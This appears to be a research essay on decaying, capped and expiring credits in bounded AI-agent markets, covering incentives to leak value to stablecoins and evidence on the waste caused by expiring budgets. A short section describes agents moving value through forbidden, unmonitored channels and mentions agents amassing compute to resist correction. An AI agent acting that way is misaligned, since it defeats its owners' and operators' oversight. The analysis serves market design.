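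The result reverses in the long run, when capital can change. Rehme finds that introducing decay on its own then lowers capital, income, consumption and welfare. In Menner's economy the timing is the opposite, with a loss at first and a gain later. Rehme also finds that once money decays, faster money growth raises capital, and he takes this as support for Gesell, who wanted an active money issuer.

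That support is thinner than it sounds. Rehme's long-run solution can be rearranged to give the return on capital:

r = ρ / (1 + β/(αF)), where F = 1 + δσ/(ρ + θ + 2σ)

Here ρ is people's impatience, α is capital's share of income, β and δ measure how much people value wealth and money, σ is the decay rate and θ is the rate of money growth. Without decay F is 1. Any decay pushes F above 1, which raises the return and means capital is scarcer. Faster money growth brings F back towards 1 but never to it, so in this model new money can restore only part of the capital lost to decay.

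The damage in Rehme's model comes from assuming that the charge uses up goods, which need not be true for agents. In the model's steady state, output equals consumption plus what households spend on stamps to keep their money at face value. An electronic ledger can shrink balances using almost no resources. If the charge used up no goods, the same equations would give the same capital stock at every decay rate, so decay would neither help nor hurt investment. The model's households can also avoid the charge whenever they want by holding capital instead, in any amount, however small.

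Anwar (2026), in *Begetting Silvio Gesell in the Modern Economy*, reaches a similar neutral result for ordinary times but argues for decay on other grounds. While capital pays well, people hold money only for transactions. Once the return falls below some threshold, which Anwar takes from Gesell as 5%, savers start to prefer money and investment stalls. A 5% yearly tax on money keeps it unattractive and lets investment continue until the return reaches zero. If that is right, an agent economy whose projects pay well above 5% a year doesn't have the problem the tax solves.

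Anwar proposes a digital currency that decays continuously, with the proceeds shared equally among all citizens. If the average balance is 1,000 credits and the currency decays by 5% a year, everyone gets 50 back each year. A person who holds 200 pays 10 and comes out 40 ahead, while one who holds 5,000 pays 250 and loses 200 overall. This would ease the burden on small savers, but owners could collect more rebates by opening more accounts, so the operator would have to pay each verified owner rather than each account.

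Anwar expects some savings to move into gold, art or cryptocurrencies instead of productive capital, and relies on Gesell's argument that people will learn to avoid bubbles in these assets. The paper is purely theoretical, and he calls the choice between Gesell's approach and present central banking "ultimately an empirical question".

### A few percent a year or one percent a day

The rates in these models are far lower than those that designers of digital currencies discuss. Menner's range stops at 9% a year, and a charge of 1% a day is about 70 times as high as 5% a year. It is also more than three times as high as the charge on the local money that the economist Irving Fisher promoted in the 1930s, which needed a 2% stamp every week. Menner counts those experiments among the failures. Workers accepted the notes as pay, but merchants soon ended up with them and the notes stopped circulating.

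A defender of daily decay could answer that agents trade faster than people. A household that is paid monthly and spends evenly holds the average banknote for about half a month, which costs about 0.2% at Gesell's rate. An agent that holds its credits for five hours before spending them loses the same 0.2% at 1% a day. For money that agents use only to make payments, a daily charge may therefore be no heavier than the one Gesell intended for people.

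Savings are different because an owner's plans don't speed up when the agent's payments do. The last column of the table gives the loss on credits held for 100 days. A lender who cares only about the average outcome does better lending for 100 days at no interest than holding, as long as the chance of total default is below that figure.

| Decay rate | Lost in a year | Lost in 5 hours | Lost in 100 days |
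|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2% a year (Gesell) | 5.2% | 0.003% | 1.5% |
| 5% a month (Gitcoin's example) | 46% | 0.04% | 16% |
| 2% a week (Fisher) | 65% | 0.06% | 25% |
| 1% a day | 97% | 0.2% | 63% |
| 3.17% a day (*Proof of Return*) | over 99.9% | 0.7% | 96% |

Gesell's rate of decay gives savers a reason to lend to borrowers they trust, but at 1% a day they gain by lending to almost anybody, including borrowers who will probably never repay. The welfare case for decay assumes that savings go to projects worth more than they cost. At the higher rate, savings still move out of money, but savers have little reason to check whether the projects are any good.

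### How well agents fit the models

Some agents would closely resemble Menner's households. A firm that runs a thousand agents from one shared treasury pools their risks, sends many buyers into the market and can pay for large purchases from their combined earnings. An owner with a single agent has none of these advantages. Decay could then have the effects Menner describes for large owners, while the savings ceiling keeps small owners out of large projects.

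It is less clear that agents search too little. A program can send a hundred queries for very little, and a good directory of sellers would leave decay even less to improve. But the agents in Regmi and colleagues' simulated town left almost all of a windfall unspent, which looks more like the idle money that Gesell complained about. The experiment doesn't show whether they had failed to look for worthwhile purchases or there were none to find. Before introducing decay, an operator could check how often agents with credits to spend miss sellers whose offers they would have accepted.

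The benefit also depends on what is wasted while sellers wait. Unused hours of compute or robot time can't be sold later, so quicker buying reduces waste in those markets. A dataset can sit unsold for a week without losing value, unless its contents go out of date. Menner's gain from smaller inventories therefore applies much better to markets for capacity than to markets for data.

In all of these models, people have limited ability to leave the decaying currency. Rehme assumes that state money is legal tender, so it has no rival. *A Dynamic Analysis of Nash Equilibria in Search Models with Fiat Money* (Bonetto and Iacopetta, 2018) relaxes this restriction a little. It uses Li's random confiscation in an economy where traders may refuse money and keep their goods for barter, and some do refuse at higher rates of confiscation. Gesell conceded that one country couldn't abolish interest alone.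 If houses in Germany paid nothing while houses in France still paid interest, he wrote, German savers would build in France. The operator of a bounded agent economy is in the same position as Germany, and its savers can move their money in seconds.

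## The view that limits drive value to outside venues

Gesell assumed that savers who lost money by holding banknotes would lend them out or build houses. Keynes, in *The general theory of employment, interest and money* (1936), expected many of them to hold other assets instead. In chapter 23 he praised Gesell and called the idea behind stamped money sound, but he thought Gesell had missed why people hold money. They accept a low return on it because they can spend it at once, and Keynes called the value of that convenience a liquidity premium. Other assets have smaller liquidity premiums. If a government taxed banknotes, he wrote, "a long series of substitutes would step into their shoes". His list included bank deposits, loans repayable on demand, foreign money, jewellery and precious metals.

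Keynes noticed that Gesell had closed one of these routes by planning to nationalise land, which people had at times wanted for its own sake, regardless of the rent it paid. Keynes added that the charge would have to cover at least some bank money as well. A government might manage both, but the operator of a bounded agent economy can charge only for the credits on its own ledger.

Ilgmann and Menner (2011), in *Negative Nominal Interest Rates*, describe the same difficulty in modern banking. A central bank can easily charge for money in accounts because it knows who owns them, but banknotes have no registered owner. Once the charge on accounts exceeds the cost of storing cash, depositors switch to cash. In an agent economy, credits correspond to money in accounts and a stablecoin corresponds to cash.

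### When leaving pays

An outside venue is any place to hold or trade value where the limits don't apply, and a leak is a movement of value or trade to one. Agents already have such venues. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* points out that software can control an address on a public ledger and use financial services there without an account designed for humans. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), a survey, describes stablecoins as the default unit these agents use to manage their funds. Even a safety rule about how many dollars an agent may lose in a day usually assumes that the agent uses stablecoins.

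Suppose an agent holds *B* credits that it will need in *T* days. If it stays, decay at a daily rate *d* takes B × (1 − (1 − d)^T). If it converts the credits to a stablecoin and back, it pays a fee of *c* on each conversion, or about 2cB in all. It also pays a fixed cost *F*, which covers setting up a wallet, checking the venue and any expected penalty. A 1% chance of a 3,000-credit fine, for example, adds 30 to *F*. Moving pays when

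B × (1 − (1 − d)^T) > 2cB + F

Dividing through gives the smallest balance worth moving:

B > F / (1 − (1 − d)^T − 2c)

If decay over the period takes less than the two fees, the bottom of the fraction is negative and no balance is large enough.

Suppose balances decay by 1% a day, and moving credits to an outside venue and back incurs a 1% fee each way plus a fixed cost of 50 credits. Over 30 days, decay takes 26.03% of the balance and the fees take 2%, so moving saves 24.03 credits per hundred before the fixed cost. The agent gains if it holds more than 50/0.2403, or about 208 credits. Over three days, decay takes only 2.97%, so moving saves 0.97% and the agent needs more than about 5,150 credits to gain. An agent that will spend its balance within two days never gains by moving it.

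The same fees and fixed cost give very different thresholds at the other decay rates that designers have proposed:

| Decay rate | Smallest balance worth moving for 3 days | For 30 days | For a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2% a year (Gesell) | none | none | 1,560 |
| 5% a month (Gitcoin's example) | none | 1,700 | 114 |
| 1% a day | 5,150 | 208 | 52 |
| 3.17% a day (*Proof of Return*) | 690 | 83 | 51 |

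At Gesell's rate, nobody with plans shorter than about 138 days has a reason to leave for an outside venue. This fits his intentions. According to Ilgmann and Menner, he chose roughly 5% a year to cancel money's advantage over goods that are costly to store, and he didn't want a higher rate because it could drive people to other means of payment.

The formula assumes that the outside venue pays no interest and that the agent has to convert its money back. If a seller accepts stablecoins directly, the agent pays only one fee, and the three-day threshold falls from 5,150 to about 2,540. Interest on the outside balance would lower every threshold.

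This view also assumes a fixed exchange rate, which the operator could change. Ilgmann and Menner describe a proposal by the economist Willem Buiter to stop people from avoiding a charge on account balances by switching to cash. The government would steadily devalue banknotes against the money in accounts, at the same rate as the charge. Similarly, an operator could run an exchange window where a dollar buys 1% fewer credits each day. An owner who sold 100 credits and returned after 30 days could then buy back only 74, the same number left to an owner who had kept them. But the owner who had kept them could sell the remaining 74 for as many dollars as the original 100 would have fetched. An owner who counts savings in dollars would therefore lose nothing to decay, and decay would no longer discourage saving.

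### Who leaves first

Owners with large balances and distant plans are the first to leave for outside venues. An agent that earns 100 credits a day and is saving for something a month away passes 208 credits on its third day. One that earns 2 a day never does, because its savings can't exceed 200. An agent that keeps only enough credits for the next few hours of computing need not consider leaving.

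American households show a similar pattern. Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin (2000), in *Extensive Margins and the Demand for Money at Low Interest Rates*, used a 1989 survey to study which households held any interest-bearing assets. They argue that the decision depends on the interest rate times the household's total assets, which is what the household gives up by keeping everything in plain money. Households with more assets were more likely to hold some in interest-bearing form. Those in a pension programme seemed to find it easier to start, perhaps as an owner who already has a stablecoin wallet would. At low interest rates, households' demand for money barely responded to the rate.

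How far this carries over to agents is uncertain. Some of those households probably never did the calculation, while an agent can do it every hour for every balance it holds. If agents follow the formula more closely than people do, they will leave nearer the threshold, and the human evidence understates their response. However, the agents in Regmi and colleagues' simulated town left a windfall untouched, which is a reason not to assume that agents will follow the formula more closely.

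The departure of the savers also weakens Gesell's argument that decay makes lending cheap. At 1% a day, savers who can't store their credits elsewhere gain by lending for 100 days at no interest, even to very risky borrowers. With a stablecoin available, an owner can store 5,000 credits at a cost of 150 credits, or 3%. It will then charge interest to any borrower whose chance of default is 3% or more. This illustrates Keynes's objection, because the cost of the best substitute limits how far decay can push down the return that savers demand. Lenders would choose their borrowers more carefully, which is a gain, but fewer loans would be available.

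### Caps and expiry

A balance cap gives an agent no reason to leave until its account is full. After that, further earnings are worth nothing inside the market, and almost any outside venue is better.

An agent that earns 100 credits a day under a cap of 2,000 can move 1,000 credits out every ten days to make room. With the same fees and fixed cost as before, each transfer costs 60 credits, and the agent keeps 940 that it would otherwise have lost. It would still come out ahead if the venue charged half. Under a cap, how soon the agent needs the money hardly matters, but a 30-day saver facing decay of 1% a day would reject any venue that cost more than 26%.

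The low standard matters because venues differ in quality. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* warns that stablecoins carry risks from their issuers, their collateral and the mechanism that keeps their price stable, and that these risks spread across the whole system under stress. An agent at its cap would still gain on average from moving its surplus into a stablecoin with an even chance of collapse. If many agents chose the same one, the bounded economy would depend on an asset its operator doesn't control.

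A cap can also push the trade itself outside the credit system. Suppose credits and dollars trade one for one, and a buyer offers 300 credits for a job to a seller whose account is full. The seller asks for 250 dollars in stablecoins instead. The buyer saves 50 dollars, and the seller gets 250 instead of nothing. No credits change hands, so the operator's ledger doesn't record the deal. This works only if the buyer has dollars available, as an agent with an ordinary company wallet would.

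Expiry falls between the other two kinds of limit. If credits last 20 days, an owner who will spend them within 15 has no reason to move them, but one who needs them in 30 days will lose them all by leaving them in place. For that second owner, any balance above about 51 credits is worth moving.

### Why a temporary charge can cause a lasting loss

Up to this point, each agent is assumed to decide alone whether to leave. But an agent's cost of leaving falls as others leave, because a stablecoin is more useful when more sellers accept it.

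Guidotti and Rodríguez (1992), in *Dollarization in Latin America*, model why people in high-inflation countries took to dollars. Switching currencies has a cost in their model, so nobody switches in either direction while the difference in inflation stays within a certain band. Above the band, the local currency gradually disappears, and below it, people return to it.

*Hysteresis in a simple model of currency substitution* (Uribe, 1997) adds the effect of other people's choices. In the model, households can buy each good with pesos or dollars. Paying in dollars costs extra, by an amount that varies by good and falls as the whole economy gains experience with dollars. Households use dollars for the goods where this cost is lower than the loss from inflation. No household considers that its own dollar purchases make dollars easier for everyone else to use. The economy's experience with dollars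 fades if people stop using them.

At low inflation this economy settles on pesos alone, and at high inflation it settles on a mixture of pesos and dollars. At moderate inflation either outcome can last, depending on how much experience people already have with dollars. A burst of high inflation can therefore move the economy to the mixture, where it stays after inflation returns to its old moderate level. To reverse the change, the government has to hold inflation low for long enough that people lose the habit of using dollars. It does not have to make pesos a better store of value than dollars, because paying in dollars still has costs.

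The leaving condition roughly shows what this could mean for an operator. Suppose so many agents leave under 1% decay that the fixed cost of moving falls from 50 credits to 10. The balance above which a 30-day saver gains by leaving drops from 208 credits to 42. If the operator then halves the decay rate, the threshold rises only to 84, so leaving is still more attractive than it was at the start. An operator that tests a high decay rate therefore can't count on undoing the damage by withdrawing it. In Uribe's model, though, the local currency never vanishes, because some purchases are always too awkward to make in dollars. Credits could similarly survive for purchases that an operator allows only in credits.

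### The smaller stock

Defenders of balance limits can accept nearly all of this and still think the limits work, because the amount that can leave in a single day matters more for containing a panic than whether some owners leave over a year.

If 1,000 agents each earn 100 credits a day and save everything for a year, together they hold 36.5 million credits without limits, about 9.7 million with decay of 1% a day, and 2 million with a cap of 2,000 per agent. Suppose a scare then leads agents in the unlimited economy to sell a tenth of their credits, or 3.65 million, at the exchange window. Agents in the decaying economy would have to sell more than 37% of their credits to match that amount. The capped economy couldn't match it even if every agent sold everything.

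Earlier departures make a rush to leave smaller, since savings that left in small amounts over the year can't join it. The owners most likely to have large sums at stake have already gone. Tomašev and colleagues observe that how well a sandbox can be sealed off depends partly on its share of all economic activity, and a market that holds only working balances is a smaller source of contagion. Small balances also discourage leaving, because the fixed cost of moving doesn't shrink with them.

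The reply is convincing for panics but much weaker for concentration. Suppose each of the 1,000 agents moves its savings out every 30 days. Each time, it has accumulated about 2,600 credits and pays 76 to move them, so after a year it holds roughly 30,300 outside. The operator's ledger never shows more than 2.6 million credits in total, but by then the agents control another 30 million elsewhere, more than four-fifths of what they would have had with no limits. If the danger is that a group of agents could buy up compute and resist correction, the limits have hardly reduced it and have moved the money where the operator can't see it.

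Limits give agents a stronger motive to move each credit to outside venues, but they also leave fewer credits to move, and the dispute is over which effect is larger. Without limits, the motive is close to zero and the stock of credits is large. With 1% decay, a 30-day saver gains about 24% of its balance by leaving, before the fixed cost, and the stock is about a quarter of the size. Theory can't determine which effect is larger, because that depends on how costly it is to leave and how many agents respond. It also depends on whether the designer measures the outflow on the worst day or the total for the year.

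### Leaving and rule-breaking

Two different events count as leaks. In one, an owner decides that the bounded market offers poor terms and does its business elsewhere. It may sell its credits through the official window or never buy any. This breaks no rule, so *F* includes no penalty for it, and the operator can keep the owner only by offering something that makes up for the limits. Every owner who makes this choice raises the market's permeability a little.

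In the other case, an agent moves value in a way that its owner or the operator has forbidden. For example, it might pay credits to a second agent, which sends stablecoins to a wallet that neither owner has approved. Even a small transfer matters, because it shows that the agent acts outside its instructions when it gains by doing so. In their work on safety, Tomašev and colleagues want the operator to define, monitor and gate every channel between the market and the outside. Balance limits make that harder, because they give an agent told to preserve its owner's money a reason to look for unmonitored channels.

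Penalties work only on the second kind of leak. If the expected fine raises *F* from 50 to 500 credits, the threshold for a 30-day saver under 1% decay rises from 208 to about 2,080, and many agents will never hold that much. But the owner pays the fine, so it deters an agent only if the owner supervises the agent or has told it to take fines into account.

It can be hard to tell whether an agent that moves funds out is leaving lawfully or breaking the rules. An owner might tell its agent to keep idle funds from losing value, without mentioning credits or stablecoins, and an agent that can sign its own transactions might convert the balance overnight. Whether this is allowed depends on the owner's instructions and the operator's terms, so both need to be explicit about such conversions. An operator that counts conversions at its window would record this one, but would miss owners who saw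 the decay rate in the terms and never opened an account.

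## Is money that must be spent soon spent badly?

An owner who stays in the bounded market and finds nobody to lend to can still avoid losing credits by spending them. How poor a purchase the owner should accept depends on the rule. Suppose an agent knows that in 30 days it can make a purchase worth 1 to its owner per credit spent. If balances decay by 1% a day, only 0.74 of each credit will be left by then, so the agent gains by spending today on anything worth more than 0.74 per credit. If its credits expire in 20 days, none will be left, so it gains by spending them on anything its owner values at all.

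The table gives the lowest value per credit that the agent should accept today:

| Rule | Good purchase 3 days away | Good purchase 30 days away |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Decay of 5.2% a year (Gesell) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Decay of 5% a month (Gitcoin's example) | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Decay of 1% a day | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Decay of 3.17% a day (*Proof of Return*) | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Expiry in 20 days | 1.00 | 0 |
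| Cap, for earnings that no longer fit | 0 | 0 |

Decay puts only mild pressure on agents to spend unless the rate is high or the wait is long, because a decaying credit always keeps some value. A credit loses all its value if it expires or arrives when the account is full. The best evidence concerns expiry and comes from a government.

### A budget that lapses every September

US federal agencies must commit most of their discretionary money by 30 September, the end of the fiscal year, or return it to the Treasury. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, examined how this deadline affects the timing and quality of purchases.

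Liebman and Mahoney explain wasteful spending without assuming that officials are careless. To put their explanation in terms of credits, suppose an agent receives 100 credits a month and loses whatever it doesn't spend. Routine work takes 60, and the agent keeps the other 40 in case an urgent job turns up, which happens in half of all months. In the other months, it spends the 40 on the last day on something its owner barely wants. Keeping the reserve and making the last purchase were both sensible for this owner. Liebman and Mahoney call spending wasteful when its marginal return is lower than the cost to society of the money. In their model, an agency that is unsure of its future needs spends some money wastefully in any year when those needs turn out to be small.

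A study of 14.6 million federal purchases from 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion, found that agencies committed 8.7% of the money in the last week of the fiscal year. That is 4.9 times the average of the other weeks, and even spending would have put 1.9% in each week. No major agency committed less than 3.6% in the last week. Only 3.5% of the contracts were signed that week, so the late ones were larger than usual.

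Some details suggest that the deadline itself causes the rush. A former procurement officer on the West Coast told the researchers that he got a call at 9 p.m. every 30 September, just after the fiscal year ended in the East, asking whether he could use the money in the three hours he had left. On the last day, spending on contracts under $100,000, which need less oversight, was indeed 75% higher in the Pacific time zone, with no such effect for larger contracts. Purchases of office furniture, building work and computer systems surged at the end of the year, but there was no surge in purchases of weapons systems, for which Congress often allows more time.

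### Were the late purchases worse?

A surge could be harmless if agencies planned their late purchases well. Liebman and Mahoney checked this using a public database of ratings, from 0 to 10, for major federal IT projects. Each rating combines cost, punctuality and the judgement of the agency's chief information officer. Their sample covers 686 projects with $130 billion in planned spending.

Projects in the two lowest of five rating bands received 48.7% of the money in projects that began in the last week of the year, compared with 8.6% for the rest of the year. A few very large, low-rated projects account for much of this gap. When every project counts equally, 10.6% of last-week projects and 5.7% of the others were in those two bands. A last-week project had 2.2 to 5.6 times the odds of a lower rating, depending on which other differences the researchers controlled for. Last-week projects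 scored a full point lower on average.

The whole difference comes from the information officers' judgements, since projects started in the rush were not significantly worse on cost or punctuality. The researchers point out that those two measures are unreliable because agencies can reset their cost and schedule targets after missing them. But an officer might also mark a project down because he remembers the rush. If so, the gap should be wider among officers who had been at the agency long enough to remember it, but it was about the same for long-serving and recent officers.

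Perhaps the worst contracting offices are also the ones that leave their spending until September. If so, the deadline isn't the cause, and removing it wouldn't help. The researchers found a similar drop in quality when they compared projects within the same office, but they could identify the office for only 38% of the spending, and the estimate is imprecise when large projects count for more.

It is less clear why late projects are worse. Agencies may save their least important projects for the end, or overworked staff may give each contract less attention. Some evidence suggests haste. The share of spending on contracts that were open to competition but drew only one bid rose by 1.7 percentage points at the end of the year, from a base of 20%.

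### Letting unspent money carry over

Since 1992 the Department of Justice has been able to avoid the year-end deadline for some unspent money by moving up to 4% of its annual revenue into a fund for IT and related projects, which it can use for up to five years. In the last week of the year it committed 3.4% of its annual IT spending and 9.3% of its other spending. At other agencies the shares were 12.1% for IT and 8.5% for other spending. With the same 3.6-point gap, Justice's IT share would have been about 12.9%, so the right to carry money over seems to have cut it by 9.5 percentage points.

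This also counts against a more innocent explanation of the surge, that agencies buy the same list of projects every year, best first, so the poorer ones come last. Carrying money over wouldn't change the timing of such a list. The evidence that carrying money over improves quality is much weaker, because it rests on a single project. Justice had 15 IT projects in the database, and the only one it began in the last week had the highest rating.

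To estimate what carry-over is worth, Liebman and Mahoney fitted a model to the size of the surge and the drop in quality. They found that Congress could let agencies keep unspent money, cut their budgets by 13%, and still get the same value from what they bought. The agent above illustrates this saving. It needs 60 credits in half of its months and 100 in the other half, an average of 80, but without carry-over the operator has to issue 100 every month to cover the urgent job. The 13% figure depends on the curve the researchers assumed for the value of spending, though a different curve gave similar results. It also assumes that officials don't procrastinate. If they do, a deadline has some value because it gets stalled projects moving.

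A limited grace period can capture most of the gain from unlimited carry-over. According to the article's online appendix, Liebman and Mahoney found that a grace period of one month after the end of the year gives 41% of that gain, two months give 66% and four months give 90%. Two-year budgets with no carry-over between them give 64%. A short grace period works well because the new budget has already arrived and serves as a reserve, so the agency can spend the old money without hurrying. If the same proportions held for a monthly allowance of credits, ten extra days would capture about 90% of the gain. An agent that receives 100 credits a month, each good for 40 days, could never hold more than 200, which would satisfy a designer who wants small balances.

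The gain disappears if Congress subtracts whatever an agency carries over from its next budget, because the agency then has no reason to carry anything over. An operator could make the same mistake without noticing. If it tops up every account to 100 credits on the first of the month, an agent with 40 left receives 60 and an agent with nothing left receives 100. Both start the month with the same balance, so the first agent gained nothing by saving 40 credits. To avoid this, the operator has to issue each agent the same amount regardless of what it has left. Congress can't easily promise to ignore carryover, but in the model, even a one-in-four chance that it will keep its word secures more than half of the gain. An operator can make a firmer promise by writing the rule into its ledger, as long as owners trust it not to rewrite the ledger.

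### Which parts apply to agents

An official or a software agent holding money that is about to expire gives up nothing by spending it. The agent may be more thorough about spending it all, since a person can forget the deadline.

Officials have another reason to empty their accounts, since Congress may take unspent money as a sign that an agency needs less and cut its next budget. Liebman and Mahoney mention this motive but don't measure it separately, so the surge may overstate what an expiry date would do alone. An agent would have the same motive only if its owner or the operator set each allowance based on how much the agent used last time.

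Haste should also matter less for agents, which can compare offers as carefully in the last hour of the month as in the first. The exception is a purchase that a person has to check. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that higher bids may need extra approval, and if many agents ask for it on the same evening, their owners will be as rushed as the contracting staff in September.

Sellers also behave differently when the money itself expires. A Defense Department employee described merchants waiting outside contracting offices on 30 September in case money came through, since dollars paid to a contractor don't lapse in October. But under Scovil and Nanjundappa's design, credits keep their expiry date when they change hands, so a seller who won't need anything for a week will refuse credits with a day left or ask for more of them. The rush would then start earlier, and the price of an item would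 also depend on the age of the buyer's credits.

Federal law bars an agency from using this year's money to order petrol for next year, and spending on fuel hardly rises in September, when the fiscal year ends. Agents will certainly need compute next month, much as agencies will need petrol. If the operator lets agents prepay for compute, they will put expiring credits into it and waste very little, but prepaying is also a way to save. If the operator forbids prepayment, agents have to spend the credits on something they need less.

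A poor purchase isn't always a waste, because the price only moves credits from one owner to another. A last-minute job worth 5 credits to the buyer's owner is a net gain, whatever the buyer paid, if it runs on otherwise idle machines and costs 2 credits in electricity.

### What bids reveal when agents can save

Poor purchases are not the only cost, because expiry also makes prices less informative. Consider two agents that compete for two items, one after the other. Each agent receives one credit before each auction. The higher bidder wins and pays its bid, the loser keeps its credit, and a tie goes to lot. The items are worth different amounts to the agents' owners:

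| | First item | Second item |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10 | 1 |
| Agent B | 3 | 8 |

If credits can be saved, A bids its credit on the first item and B bids nothing, so A wins an item worth 10 to it. B enters the second auction with two credits against A's one, bids more than one, and wins an item worth 8 to it. The total is 18, the most that any allocation could give. If B bid its credit on the first item instead, it would have an even chance of winning that item, which is worth only 3 to B, and then being outbid for the second. B would therefore expect 5.5 instead of a certain 8.

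If credits expire after each auction, agents can't save, so each bids its whole credit both times and both auctions end in ties. The expected value is half of 13 for the first item and half of 9 for the second, or 11 in all. Each agent expects 5.5, which is less than it would get with saving. Because both agents are worse off, there is a loss even though 10 for one owner and 8 for another may not be on the same scale.

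Expiry also makes prices less informative. With expiry, both items sell for one credit, and they would sell for one credit whatever they were worth, as long as both agents wanted them a little. With saving, B bids nothing for the first item and more than one credit for the second, which shows that the second matters more to it. A low bid today is informative only because the bidder can keep its credits for a day that matters more.

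Decay alone does no harm in this example. If B's saved credit shrinks to 0.9 or even 0.1, B still has more than A in the second auction. A cap of one credit per account does as much harm as expiry, but a cap of two does none. Decay starts to matter over more rounds. An agent that stays out of 30 daily auctions to prepare for an important one has 26 credits left with 1% decay a day, and fewer than 20 with 3.17%.

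Saving helps only because the two agents most want different items. Suppose instead that A values the items at 10 and 1, and B values them at 9 and 2. B would rather take its chance on the first item than wait for the second, so both agents bid their full balance on the first item and the tie is broken at random. The expected total value is 11 whether or not they can save.

### Auctions that rely on saving

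Researchers have studied this kind of auction for years under the name of artificial currency, usually for settings where charging real money would seem unfair. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2022) models a large population in which pairs of agents meet at random and compete for a resource, such as the right to cross a junction first. Agents bid with credits called karma, and the winner pays its bid either to the loser or into a pool that everybody shares. Karma buys nothing outside the system, so its only value is the future access it gives.

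In the main case, most days are ordinary, a few are ten times as urgent, and agents often know a day ahead that an urgent one is coming. Agents who care about the future bid little on ordinary days, and the outcome is close to what an all-knowing planner would achieve by always serving the more urgent agent. An agent that ignored the future would have no reason to save credits, and expiring credits would make even a far-sighted agent bid that way.

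People manage this only partly. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 400 online participants played 50 rounds in groups of 20. Everyone started with 9 credits. Each round, the computer paired players at random and told each one privately whether winning would be worth 1 point or, in the more urgent rounds, 5 or 9 depending on the group. The winner's payment was shared equally among all the players. The game capped balances at 18 credits, and players who reached the cap received no share until they had spent some.

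About 90% of the participants scored better than a coin toss would have, and most of the rest had dropped out during the game. The median gain was around 11 or 12%. A perfect allocation would have beaten the coin toss by a third in the groups where urgent rounds were common and by half in the groups where they were rare. The participants' main mistake was bidding too much in rounds that weren't urgent. They already spent too readily without an expiry date, so a deadline would have pushed them further in the wrong direction.

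The cap evidently didn't ruin the auction, and in theory the game could have reached more than 99% of the possible gain. But the cap was twice the average balance and applied to every group, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the cap reduced the gain. The players' mistakes are also weak evidence about agents. In Regmi and colleagues' simulated town, agents left a windfall almost untouched, so they might bid too little rather than too much.

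Agents may also find it easier than people to learn how much a credit is worth. *To Spend or to Gain* (2024) treats learning this as the main obstacle to repeated auctions in artificial currency, because bidders have no outside price from which to judge what their credits can buy. It proposes a rule for adjusting bids with experience. The rule is eventually optimal for a single bidder who faces stable competition, and bidding settles down if everyone follows it. The proof assumes that bidders can keep credits from one round to the next.

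Other designs issue all the credits at the start. *Robust Pseudo-Markets for Reusable Public Resources* (Banerjee, Fikioris and Tardos, 2023) uses the example of astronomers who share a telescope. Each gets credits in proportion to her fair share of the observing time and bids whenever something interesting appears in the sky. The benchmark is what an astronomer would get by using her fair share at the moments that suit her best, with no competitors. With the right minimum price for long bookings, a simple bidding strategy gives her at least half of this on average, however the others bid, and no mechanism without money can guarantee everyone more.

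An example shows how much this depends on saving. Suppose ten agents share a machine equally, and each has one urgent round in ten, worth 100, and nine ordinary rounds worth 1 each. An agent that used its fair share only for urgent rounds would average 10 per round, which is the benchmark. If credits expire after every round, all ten agents bid everything every round and the winner is picked at random, so each agent averages about 1.1 per round. That is 11% of the benchmark, compared with a guaranteed 50% if credits don't expire.

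Credits that last for a fixed number of rounds also expire, and these designs still work. *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (Onyeze, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that each divide their true values by a constant before reporting them. They choose the constant so that their credits run out as the last round ends, and the researchers call these "the natural strategies when using AI agents". An agent with a constant of 5 reports 2 when an item is worth 10 and 0.2 when it is worth 1. If it is spending credits too fast, it raises the constant.

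The general case against expiry dates is weaker for an agent that can predict its average needs and has many rounds in which to adjust, because it will have little left to waste at the end. The federal surge came from needs that agencies couldn't predict. Pacing can also fail in a group. Onyeze and colleagues consider goods that several agents use at once and pay for jointly, such as telescope data. If the others bid so aggressively that they run out of credits early, an agent may do best by running out early too, because nobody will be left to share the cost later.

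Saving can also make prices a worse guide to current demand. *Auctions with Tokens* (Canidio, 2021) analyses a seller who accepts payment only in a token that buyers can keep or trade. When the items on sale today aren't worth much, some bidders buy tokens to hold for later, which raises the token's price today. Suppose the seller issues 100 tokens, destroys each one after use, and sells items for $50 today and an expected $200 tomorrow. Ignoring interest, the token costs $2.50 on both days, since anybody could profit from a difference. An operator who judged today's demand by the token's price could not tell that it is only a quarter of tomorrow's. Canidio's tokens trade freely for dollars, so this concern applies to credits with an open exchange window. Decay would reduce it, because credits held for tomorrow would lose value.

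### Budgets that an operator refreshes

Tomašev and colleagues propose an auction based on an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user receives the same number of credits, and their agents bid for compute, datasets or priority in a queue. The auction relies on bids reflecting how much each user wants a resource, and prices form as bids accumulate. The result is fair if no user would prefer another user's combination of resources and unspent credits to their own.

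Unspent credits count in that test, and they become worthless when they expire. An owner who finds nothing worth buying this month may be content with keeping 100 credits to spend next month. If the credits expire first, the same owner has nothing and would rather have had anyone else's compute.

The researchers expect the operator to refresh credits at intervals, either by adding new credits to whatever agents have left or by resetting every account to the same starting amount. Adding credits preserves the reason to bid low, as in the auction where American food banks bid for donations, but agents that rarely buy will build up large balances. Resetting accounts keeps agents equal and has the same effect as the monthly top-up described earlier.

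If the operator resets accounts, the interval matters more than the amount. If accounts reset after every auction, bids no longer show how much an owner wants anything. With a monthly reset, agents can save within the month, but on the last day they will all bid whatever they have left. Prices would then rise even if nobody needed more compute than usual, and an operator who mistook the rise for higher demand might buy machines it doesn't need. Resetting accounts on different days would spread the rise over the month, though each agent would still face its own deadline. Banerjee and colleagues' guarantee suggests that the interval should be long enough for each agent to have many urgent needs, since half of a fair share is worth little in a month when no urgent need arises.

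### Allowances for AI use

Many AI subscriptions already work as budgets that expire. The subscriber pays a fixed fee for a set amount of use, the limit resets every few hours or every week, and any unused allowance expires. If subscribers behave like federal agencies, they are likely to use the service sparingly at first, to keep a reserve, and heavily just before the reset.

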